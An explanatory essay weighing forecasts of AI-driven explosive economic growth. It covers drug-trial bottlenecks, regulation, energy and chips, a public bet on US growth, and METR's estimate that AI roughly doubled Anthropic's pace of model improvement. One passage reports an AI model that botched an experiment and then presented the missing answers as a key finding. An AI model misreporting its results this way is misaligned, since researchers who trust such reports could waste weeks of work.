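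These scenarios are not forecasts, and they rely heavily on AI's own judgement. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), one language model rated how well AI could do each task, and another assigned the sessions to tasks. In a test with artificial conversations, the second model chose the right task 69 percent of the time. Researchers' use of Claude does fit the scenarios. They spend 29 percent of their research time gathering data, but only about 12 percent of their sessions with Claude are for that work, and they barely use it for physical tasks.

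Studies from two other companies suggest the same. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) finds that reading and writing make up over half of the average academic's scientific messages to ChatGPT. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 scientists for Google. The scientists said that AI saves them nearly 7 hours a week and that they put most of that time into more research, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Such a backlog should grow if AI speeds up thinking but not experiments.

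Even a fifteenfold rise in research output would raise growth only temporarily. If every field achieved that rise and the results did not lead to further automation, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that technology would eventually be about 2.4 times as advanced as otherwise. Doubling research output would eventually make technology 25 percent more advanced.

### A drug with a seven-year trial

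Drug development shows how a step of fixed length limits the gain from speeding up other steps. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one important task in drug design vastly faster, but Benjamin Jones argues that this alone has not sped up the whole process much. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company needs five years to find a promising drug and test it in the laboratory, then seven years to test it in patients. Suppose also that one in ten drugs that enter patient trials works.

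| | Without AI | AI speeds up laboratory work | AI also picks better drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | 5 years | 6 months | 6 months |
| Trials in patients | 7 years | 7 years | 7 years |
| Total time | 12 years | 7.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Rounds of development in 60 years | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Working drugs per 100 trials | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Making the laboratory work ten times as fast makes the whole process only 1.6 times as fast. Even instant laboratory work would make it no more than 1.7 times as fast, unless biology and approval rules allowed shorter trials. This limit matters most when each new drug builds on the last trial's results, because the company can then complete only eight rounds in 60 years, however capable its AI is.

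Even if each trial takes a fixed time, a company can run more trials at once. If it starts ten times as many, it gets ten times as many working drugs after the same wait, provided the new candidates are as good as the old ones. AI can also raise the success rate, as in the last column, by weeding out drugs that would fail, though it is uncertain how well it can do this for truly new drugs. Studies that Bazzichi and colleagues cite found that AI helped most with drugs of medium novelty, and at firms with enough expertise to spot its false leads.

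Running ten times as many trials would also take far more clinics, nurses and volunteers. AI that only does research can't supply them, but robots that do ordinary work could at least build the clinics and do some of the nursing.

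## How much would regulation, physical limits and slow adoption delay growth?

Robots could build clinics, but someone would still have to approve the site, connect the power and make the robots. Some such obstacles only delay fast growth, while others lower the growth rate an economy can eventually reach. The table compares the two effects for an economy that would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year.

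| | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 15 times today's | 237 times |
| Growth of 2% for five years, then 20% | 6.8 times | 105 times |
| Growth of 10% throughout | 4.2 times | 17 times |

A five-year delay leaves the economy a little under half as large as it would have been, and that proportion stays the same however long growth continues. With a lower growth rate, the economy falls further behind every year.

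Slow adoption can also spread a one-time gain over a longer period. If AI makes people ten times as rich over 15 years, growth averages 16.6 percent a year. If the same gain takes 30 years, growth averages 8 percent a year, and if it takes 50 years, 4.7 percent.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. They accept that nothing in growth theory limits an economy to single-digit growth, and that a textbook model with ordinary-looking numbers can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. Their baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth covers only the next 10 to 15 years, and they call growth above 10 percent in that period extremely unlikely. For comparison, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) notes that the spread of broadband lifted US growth by about one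 point in the late 1990s, to around 5 percent.

According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research and development.

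The first assumption may be stricter than necessary. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations with the GATE model in which growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. But Baumol effects are weak in GATE, so that result depends on the second assumption.

The second assumption fails if spending moves to things that machines can't fully produce. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational" goods, which people value because a person provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to relational goods, much as workers once moved from farms to factories and offices.

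Trammell explains that statisticians measure growth in real consumption by averaging the growth in the quantities of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. If the quantity of automated goods grows by 50 percent a year and that of everything else by 2 percent, growth in real consumption depends on the share of spending that goes to automated goods.

| Share of spending on automated goods | Overall growth |
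|---|---|
| 50% | 26% |
| 27% | 15% |
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 4.4% |

At an elasticity of 0.5 between the two groups of goods, the share of spending on human-made goods would rise over time. An economy that starts in the top row would drop below 10 percent growth after a little over four years and to about 3 percent after ten. To keep growth high, machines would have to take over production of the remaining goods as fast as spending shifts toward them. If the elasticity were one, spending shares would stay constant, and even an economy that spent 30 percent on human-made goods could keep growing by more than 30 percent a year. A preference for human service is therefore a serious obstacle to growth only if people spend a growing share of their income on it.

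The third assumption is about demand. The Bennett School's article criticises economic studies of AI because almost all of them look at how much more people could produce, and few examine what the extra output would be for. Growth has to satisfy somebody's needs or wants. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, so many households would have less to spend. The owners of capital would have more, and total demand could hold up if they spent it on data centres and factories, but demand might fall if they expected too few customers to justify the investment.

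A cyberattack would mostly slow growth temporarily. If attacks destroyed 5 percent of output in a year when the economy would have grown by 15 percent, growth that year would be about 9 percent. Frequent attacks could do lasting harm by making firms reluctant to let AI run anything important.

### The assumptions are not independent

Moll and Imas list five conditions that must all hold, which makes the outcome look unlikely, but they don't give probabilities. If the conditions were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, all five would hold about 3 percent of the time. If the first had a 50 percent chance and each later one had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones held, all five would hold about 20 percent of the time.

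The second calculation is closer to the truth because several of the assumptions are more likely to hold if others do. Automated research would speed up the development of robots, which would automate more of the economy. That would leave fewer unautomated goods for spending to move to. High profits from automation would also give firms a reason to invest.

Advances in AI could themselves slow growth. Fast automation could weaken demand by taking away wages, and more capable AI could carry out worse cyberattacks, though it could also help stop them.

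The fifth assumption isn't strictly necessary. Trammell and Korinek found that machines that do all the work of production can bring very fast growth even while people still do the research. But full automation within 15 years is hard to imagine without a lot of automated research, so dropping the assumption raises the odds only slightly. Moll and Imas's argument therefore rests mainly on the first two assumptions, which amount to the weak-links argument with a time limit.

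### What the bet would settle

In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho bet money on this view against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie of Google DeepMind and Tom Cohen. Under the terms, published as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level recorded at least a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as persons, even if official statistics later include AI systems.

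Moll's side staked $240,000 against $60,000, so the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Imas has since joined Moll, and Albanie, a colleague of Imas, has raised his stake. In *Roundup #88*, the economics blogger Smith (2026) put the total at $425,000 and noted that most people on the fast-growth side are AI researchers. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, described both sides as sincere and favored Moll's.

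The bet tests a narrower claim than the essay makes. Growth of 12 percent in 2032, or of 30 percent starting in 2035, would refute Moll and Imas's main claim, but Moll would still win the bet. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP grows 15.4 percent in 2030, which would be very close to the bet's threshold after subtracting population growth.

The stakes are also an imperfect guide to what the bettors believe. If the fast-growth side wins, everyone will probably be much richer, so the winnings will matter less to the winners. Someone who bets on fast growth purely for the money should therefore want a better than 20 percent chance of winning.

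Official GDP may also be a poor measure of prosperity. Trammell argues that once general-purpose robots can build copies of themselves, prosperity could explode without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse. MacAskill's side could therefore be right about how much life improves but still lose if the result is judged by GDP.

### Land, energy and other scarce inputs

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections to explosive growth. They considered AI that can flexibly replace people across most of the economy, and put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Their horizon is much longer than Moll and Imas's, so a reader could agree with both.

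Erdil and Besiroglu found most of the objections indecisive because the objections lacked numbers. People who said land or energy would stop growth rarely calculated how much growth would come first. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much GDP. Even if that is true, an economy growing by 30 percent a year would take 13 years to become 30 times as large, and by then it might be using different resources.

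Erdil and Besiroglu use the r of 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy. If AI can replace labour, investment can increase every input except the fixed ones. Suppose 10 percent of income goes to fixed inputs such as land. Doubling everything else then has 90 percent of the effect of doubling all inputs, but better technology adds the equivalent of another 32 percent. The total is 122 percent, and growth is hyperbolic whenever the total exceeds 100 percent. By this calculation, almost a third of income could go to fixed inputs without preventing hyperbolic growth.

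Davidson, Halperin and colleagues got a similar result for partial automation. In their model, a fixed input that receives 10 percent of income raises the threshold for explosive growth only from 13 to 14 percent of tasks. The four feedback effects show why, if the fixed input's share comes out of capital's:

| Feedback through | No fixed input | Fixed input with 10% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 × f | 1 × f |
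| Chip research | 5 × f | 5 × f |
| Other research | 0.53 × f | 0.46 × f |
| Goods and services | 1 × f | 0.86 × f |
| Share of tasks (f) at which growth explodes | 13.3% | 13.7% |

The fixed input weakens only the last two effects, which were already small. The fixed input matters more if software and chip research don't take off. If AI is used only in the rest of the economy, the threshold rises from 65 to 76 percent. If people still did all the research, automating every other job would not be enough.

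Both calculations assume an elasticity of substitution of one between the fixed input and everything else. If the elasticity is below one, output has a ceiling. The weak-links formula gives that ceiling for an input that now receives 10 percent of income and whose supply and productivity never increase.

| Elasticity | Highest possible output | Years to get there at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times today's | 4 |
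| 0.5 | 10 times | 9 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 26 |
| 1 | no limit | |

The threshold's move from 13 to 14 percent is therefore much less reassuring than it looks. At an elasticity of 0.3, a fixed input could stop explosive growth almost as soon as it starts. But very few inputs are fixed in the way the table assumes. American farms, for example, produce nearly three times as much as they did in 1948, on less land. If an economy gets twice as much out of each acre, the ceiling that land puts on output also doubles.

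Energy is even less fixed, because the sunlight that reaches the ground carries several thousand times as much energy as people use. Energy use could grow by 30 percent a year for about three decades before it matched that amount, though solar panels would compete with farms and forests for land long before then. Over the next 15 years, how fast people can build power plants matters far more than how much energy nature supplies.

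### Chips, power plants and factories

Erdil and Besiroglu also worked out how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth of 30 percent a year without any technical progress. The cost of an AI system that does one person's work must be no more than:

$150,000 × (share of output that people invest)^(10/7)

A computer able to match the brain's calculations costs an estimated $15,000. At that price, growth passes 30 percent if people invest at least 20 percent of output, which is normal for rich countries. The $15,000 is the weakest number in the calculation because it assumes software as efficient as the brain. If an AI worker cost $30,000 instead, the investment needed would rise to 32 percent of output, which East Asian countries have managed but the US has not.

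It is therefore important that hardware stays cheap, but some of it has become expensive in 2026. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) reports that, according to the market researcher IDC, AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the world's memory-chip capacity. IDC expects phone shipments to fall by about 14 percent this year and again next year. So far AI companies are outbidding phone makers, and the shortage has hurt phone buyers more than it has slowed AI.

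New factories can end a shortage like this, but they take years to build. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there at the end of 2024. A plant also needs specialised machines from a handful of suppliers, who would have to expand too. If demand for chips jumped, supply would probably take three to five years to catch up, and if demand kept rising, supply could stay several years behind.

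Adding power supply takes about as long. A typical US power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from a grid connection request to delivering electricity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A powerful AI chip, with its cooling and networking, uses somewhat more than a kilowatt, so running one for each of America's 165 million workers would take about 200 gigawatts, or around 40 percent of the country's current average electricity output.

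Delays of this length don't necessarily lower the growth rate much. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their calculation with investment that takes several years to turn into working AI systems, and growth was only slightly slower. But their result applies to an economy that already has a large and growing stock of AI workers. For a forecast that ends in 2033, a single five-year wait for power and chips could take up most of the remaining time.

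In their debate, Clancy and Besiroglu discussed poorer countries that have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. China grew around 10 percent a year for decades, so an economy can build factories, power stations and cities at that pace. But those countries could copy technology that already worked elsewhere and move large numbers of farm workers into factories. An economy led by AI would have to develop the machines it was building, at least at first.

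### Voters and regulators

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. According to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), they sided against the industry almost every time. The US has thousands of counties and towns, and these votes rule out few of them, so a developer who loses one can usually build in another county after a delay of months, or perhaps a year or two. The delay could be much longer if whole states adopted restrictions, or if the most suitable places near power lines were among the first to refuse.

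Rules about using AI may last longer than rules about building it. Waymo's driverless cars illustrate that a good safety record doesn't guarantee permission to drive. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. California still barred the cars from freeways in November after several drove into a closed construction zone, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo, which said nobody was hurt, then stopped freeway rides nationwide.

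The company could fix that fault within months, and its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. But adoption as a whole is taking decades. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and half a million rides is still only about one in ten thousand of the car trips Americans take in a week. If the number of rides doubled every year, driverless cars would need about another 12 years to provide half of all trips. Regulation is only part of the reason for the delay, because the company also has to buy cars, map cities and show that the system copes with snow.

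Office work may change much faster than driving, because a law firm can start using a new AI model in an afternoon, has less to build, and is less likely to injure people. But the firm still has to decide who checks the work and who pays for mistakes, and courts may take years to rule on what they accept.

### Would competition wear restrictions down?

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but they doubt that it would, because governments would have to coordinate worldwide for a long time and control a great many developers while better chips and algorithms kept making AI cheaper to train. Countries would also have a very strong incentive to abandon the restrictions. If one country's economy grew by 30 percent a year and another's by 2 percent, the size of the first relative to the second would more than triple within five years.

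Explosive growth in one country might be enough to make the world economy grow explosively. Suppose a country with 5 percent of world output allows such growth and expands by 30 percent a year, while the rest of the world grows by 2 percent. After about 15 years, that country would produce about two-thirds of the world's output, and the world economy would be growing by about 20 percent a year. Restrictions everywhere else would have delayed explosive global growth by about 15 years, assuming the country could get the materials and chips it needed.

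In the United States, Smith writes, the opponents of slowing AI down include investors, people who fear losing a race with China, and the Trump administration, which worries about economic growth. But Smith thinks they are losing the argument with the public, because polls show that most voters in both parties think AI is moving too fast.

Nuclear power is the usual counterexample. It causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, and France built most of its reactors in about two decades. But its share of US electricity has stayed at roughly a fifth since about 1990, and the two newest US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened about seven years late. Americans did not change their minds even though the country's rivals kept building reactors.

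The comparison with nuclear power is weaker than it seems. Coal and gas produced the same electricity at a similar price, so the US barely fell behind by not building more reactors. A country that turned down growth of 20 or 30 percent a year would fall noticeably behind within a few years.

Housing is a better counterexample, since the value at stake is enormous. A typical home in San Francisco costs more than $1 million, yet the city has strictly limited building for decades. Existing residents would have to put up with the noise and lost views from new buildings, while many of the people who would benefit live elsewhere and can't vote there. Data centres similarly burden their neighbours while many of the benefits go to people elsewhere, but unlike homes, they can serve customers from a thousand miles away.

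Competition should therefore weaken limits on building AI more than limits on using it. If one state refuses a data centre, another can host it. But a rule that only licensed people may diagnose patients applies where the patients live, and competition from foreign hospitals puts little pressure on governments to change it. Such a rule could last for decades. It would also affect the bet more than Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast, because the bet is about the US alone and their forecast is about the world economy.

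Even so, rules that protected one large industry would leave room for fast growth elsewhere. Health care makes up about 18 percent of US GDP. If its output never rose again, the task elasticity was 0.5 and machines did everything else in unlimited amounts, the economy could still become 5.6 times as large, which over 15 years is growth of about 12 percent a year. Growth would stay within Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent for that long only if the restrictions covered about half of the economy or machines were slow to take over the rest.

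## Is automated research already speeding up AI progress or the economy?

AI companies can already measure how quickly AI is automating their own work. But people often confuse three meanings of an AI "speed-up": time saved on a task, faster research across a whole lab, and faster GDP growth. Saving a huge amount of time on one task may speed up the lab's research only a little and have no visible effect on GDP.

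### From a faster task to a faster lab

Suppose a researcher spends five hours of a ten-hour day writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The coding now takes half an hour, and everything else still takes five hours. The same work takes 5.5 hours instead of ten, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done in a day. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's output.

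The lab gains less than the researcher because its experiments need as many chips as before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

AI progress as a whole speeds up even less, because part of it comes from using more computing power to train models. The table continues the example, assuming that better software accounts for half of AI progress.

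| What speeds up | By how much |
|---|---|
| Coding | 10 times |
| Everything the researcher does | 1.8 times |
| The lab's research, with the same chips | 1.4 times |
| AI progress as a whole | 1.2 times |

If automated research helps a lab finish a better model six months early, GDP rises only when hospitals, law firms and other businesses use the model to produce more.

### Time saved on tasks

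In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether 16 open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower.

AI has improved a lot since then, so the slowdown no longer applies. METR tried to measure the effect again, but according to Kwa, developers had come to like AI so much that it could no longer run a proper trial. The developers who would lose the most by working without AI are the least likely to take part, so any trial would probably understate the gain.

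Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answer was that AI made their tasks 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, though the project hardly needed one.

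Even the lower figures may be too high. Looking back, the typical respondent put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but around that time METR's trial found a slowdown among a different group of people. METR also examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check public work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

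### What AI companies publish

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold.

Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain. Kwa tried to work out how much research the extra code represents. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and can now divide their time differently, 8 times the code implies about 8^0.5, or 2.8, times the research output. That is more than in the ten-hour-day example because researchers can use cheap code to replace some of their other work. The estimate hardly changes with how easily they can do this:

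- If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers would have moved their time away from coding. To produce 8 times the code anyway, they must have become at least 23 times as fast at it, which would have freed many hours for other work.
- If code is a good replacement, they would have spent more time coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour would explain the extra code.

Either way, the researcher's output rises by a factor of 2.7 to 3. But AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In the 2025 trial, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Kwa's estimate is corrected for this, and AI speeds up important code less than routine code, the estimate drops to about 2. Kwa settles on 2.5, which some METR colleagues dispute. By Greenblatt's rule, a 2.5-fold rise in researchers' productivity would make the lab's research about 1.7 times as fast.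 Doubling the lab's speed would require a 3.5-fold rise by the same rule.

Anthropic's tests also show which parts of research AI does well. The best Claude model in April 2026 sped up the code for training a small model by a factor of 52. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to speed it up by a factor of 4. In another test, Claude agents tried to get a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

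OpenAI has published less that outsiders can use to calculate a speed-up. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called the model the automated AI research intern he had wanted, but his description doesn't show how much faster the company works.

### How much faster is a whole lab?

METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from August to October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers abilities on well-specified tasks, as measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

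| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the test scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the case for steady acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The public models alone could also fit a single jump in spring 2026, with no other change in pace.

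AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, partway through METR's comparison period, so these models could explain some of the difference. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI itself now accounts for about 80 percent of it.

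Outsiders can't check that 80 percent because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR took no payment for the work and was free to publish its main conclusions. Anthropic's own public statements were more cautious. In an August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report said a factor above 2 was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

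Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, reasons backwards from a doubling in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

1. Software is only one source of AI progress. To double the total, software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Software progress needs both researchers and experiments. If they matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, researchers must become 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as fast.
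3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the researchers' speed-up has to be about tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. But Kwa's estimate for the spring was only 2.5 times. For both to be right, the effect of AI on researchers must have quadrupled in about half a year. This is possible because Anthropic's internal models improved a lot in that time. Researchers may also matter more, relative to computing power, than Cotra assumes. Or the test scores may exaggerate how fast the models are improving. The staff's estimates can't settle this. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic employees provided little evidence about the risk from automated research.

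### From one lab to a forecast for 2027

METR's figures led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI now speeds up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. This matches METR's numbers, because 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Lifland and colleagues then ask when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

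| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| The group's own model, using only runs in which the speed-up is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Each gain in test scores speeds up research by more than the last, as it has recently | July or December 2027 |
| AI takes over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | late 2027 |
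| The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

All of the forecasters now think this AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Most of the methods extend a recent trend and ignore any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. But the five rows are not fully independent evidence for 2027, because several use the same METR estimate or other data from Anthropic, and an error in those would shift their dates together. The February date also depends on how the speed-up developed. Lifland and colleagues' model predicts a later arrival if they also assume that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May 2026.

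The estimate surprised the forecasters. In August, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November at less than 4 percent. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, people who follow AI closely underestimated how much it would speed up progress in 2026.

However, a doubled pace does not show that the returns to research, r, exceed one. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, automation makes progress jump at first even when r is much too low for an explosion. Anthropic's computing power was also growing quickly all year, while a software intelligence explosion would have to continue on a fixed stock of chips.

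### Work that the models still fail

Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and writing short articles. Staff grade the results by the standards they apply to one another, and a score of 100 percent means Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of six recent models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent.

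The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from the October round. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but limited their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A researcher who trusted that result could have wasted weeks on it.

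"None on any task" understates what AI can do, because Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on most first tries, and it now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps doing this, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails. Work that scores 82 percent can also save a person a lot of time if finding and fixing the mistakes is faster than starting again.

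This helps to reconcile the test with METR's estimate. Anthropic's researchers can give AI the well-specified parts of their work and keep the judgement for themselves. But the test also gives a reason to doubt the estimate. The two leading models score about the same on Epoch's capabilities index, yet they are 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. An index that misses a difference that large could show progress doubling when progress in actual research had risen by less.

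### What the mathematical proofs show

The same generation of AI that fails at Epoch's tasks has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, a total of 880,000 hours, or as many as 440 people work in a year. In October, an Anthropic model found the core of an unexpectedly fast method for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, with no human input, according to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

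These results make it hard to argue that AI can't come up with new ideas, though they may have relied on some human help. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Finishing these proofs was an achievement either way, because nobody had managed it in decades of trying.

Mathematics also lacks most of the obstacles that slow other research, such as the years of testing on patients that new drugs still require. People had already chosen the questions and stated them exactly. A computer can check a finished proof line by line, so a wrong attempt wastes only the computing power that produced it. Thousands of agents can therefore try different approaches at once, and only one has to succeed.

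The proofs are therefore good evidence about the thinking involved in research but poor evidence about the experiments. They support the view that AI can make work very much faster when it has a clear goal and a fast way to check its results. AI research is somewhere between mathematics and drug development. Making training code run faster is close to a mathematical problem, and Claude is already far better at it than people. Finding out whether an idea works in the largest models takes a lot of computing power, and deciding which result to trust is more like Epoch's tasks.

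Even unlimited progress in mathematics would do little for GDP directly. Few people would pay for a proof about fluid flow, and an engineer designing an aircraft wing already has approximate methods that work. The economic effect depends on whether the abilities that produce proofs also help with work such as designing chips or robots.

### Data centres and productivity

AI already affects GDP through investment. US GDP grew by a little over 2 percent in 2025, the latest full year of data. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers, related equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of that year, though such investment makes up only about 4 percent of GDP.

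That figure overstates the AI boom's importance because the US imports much of the equipment. Imports don't count towards GDP, so statisticians subtract them. Suppose spending on data centres rises by $300 billion, or about 1 percent of GDP, and two-thirds of the money buys foreign chips and servers. The investment then adds only a third of a percentage point to growth. The boom also used some workers and electricity that would otherwise have gone to other projects.

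Building a data centre is also different from making the economy more productive. The construction counts in GDP even if nobody ever uses the building, and it stops adding to growth when companies stop raising their spending. US labour productivity did grow by between 2 and 3 percent in 2025, which is good compared with the 2010s but within the normal range of the past 75 years. Part of that growth may come from firms buying more equipment, and the figure alone doesn't show how much AI contributed.

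### Can the data tell the forecasts apart?

The main forecasts barely differ for 2026. The economists and AI experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues both gave a median forecast of 2.5 percent growth a year until 2030, and Jones and Tonetti's slow path is just above 2 percent. Acemoglu estimates only an extra 0.07 percentage points a year, and Goldman Sachs expects an extra 1.5 points only after wide adoption. The most extreme forecasts put very fast growth in 2030 or later. Growth of around 2 percent in 2025 fits nearly all of these forecasts. Of the paths described so far, it mainly contradicts Jones and Tonetti's fast one, in which growth was already above 4 percent in 2020.

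Productivity growth also varies a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. It was about 5 percent in 2020, when the pandemic closed many low-wage businesses, and negative in 2022. If it typically differs from its average by 1.5 points, economists would need about 4 years of data to detect an extra 1.5 points a year with reasonable confidence, 36 years to detect half a point, and more than 1,800 years to detect Acemoglu's 0.07 points. An extra 10 points would be obvious within a year, and nothing like that has happened.

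The timing makes the comparison even harder. METR dates the faster pace at Anthropic from October 2025, so the 2025 figures include at most three months of it. Many of the models behind METR's estimate were also unreleased when METR made it, so they had had almost no chance to raise productivity elsewhere.
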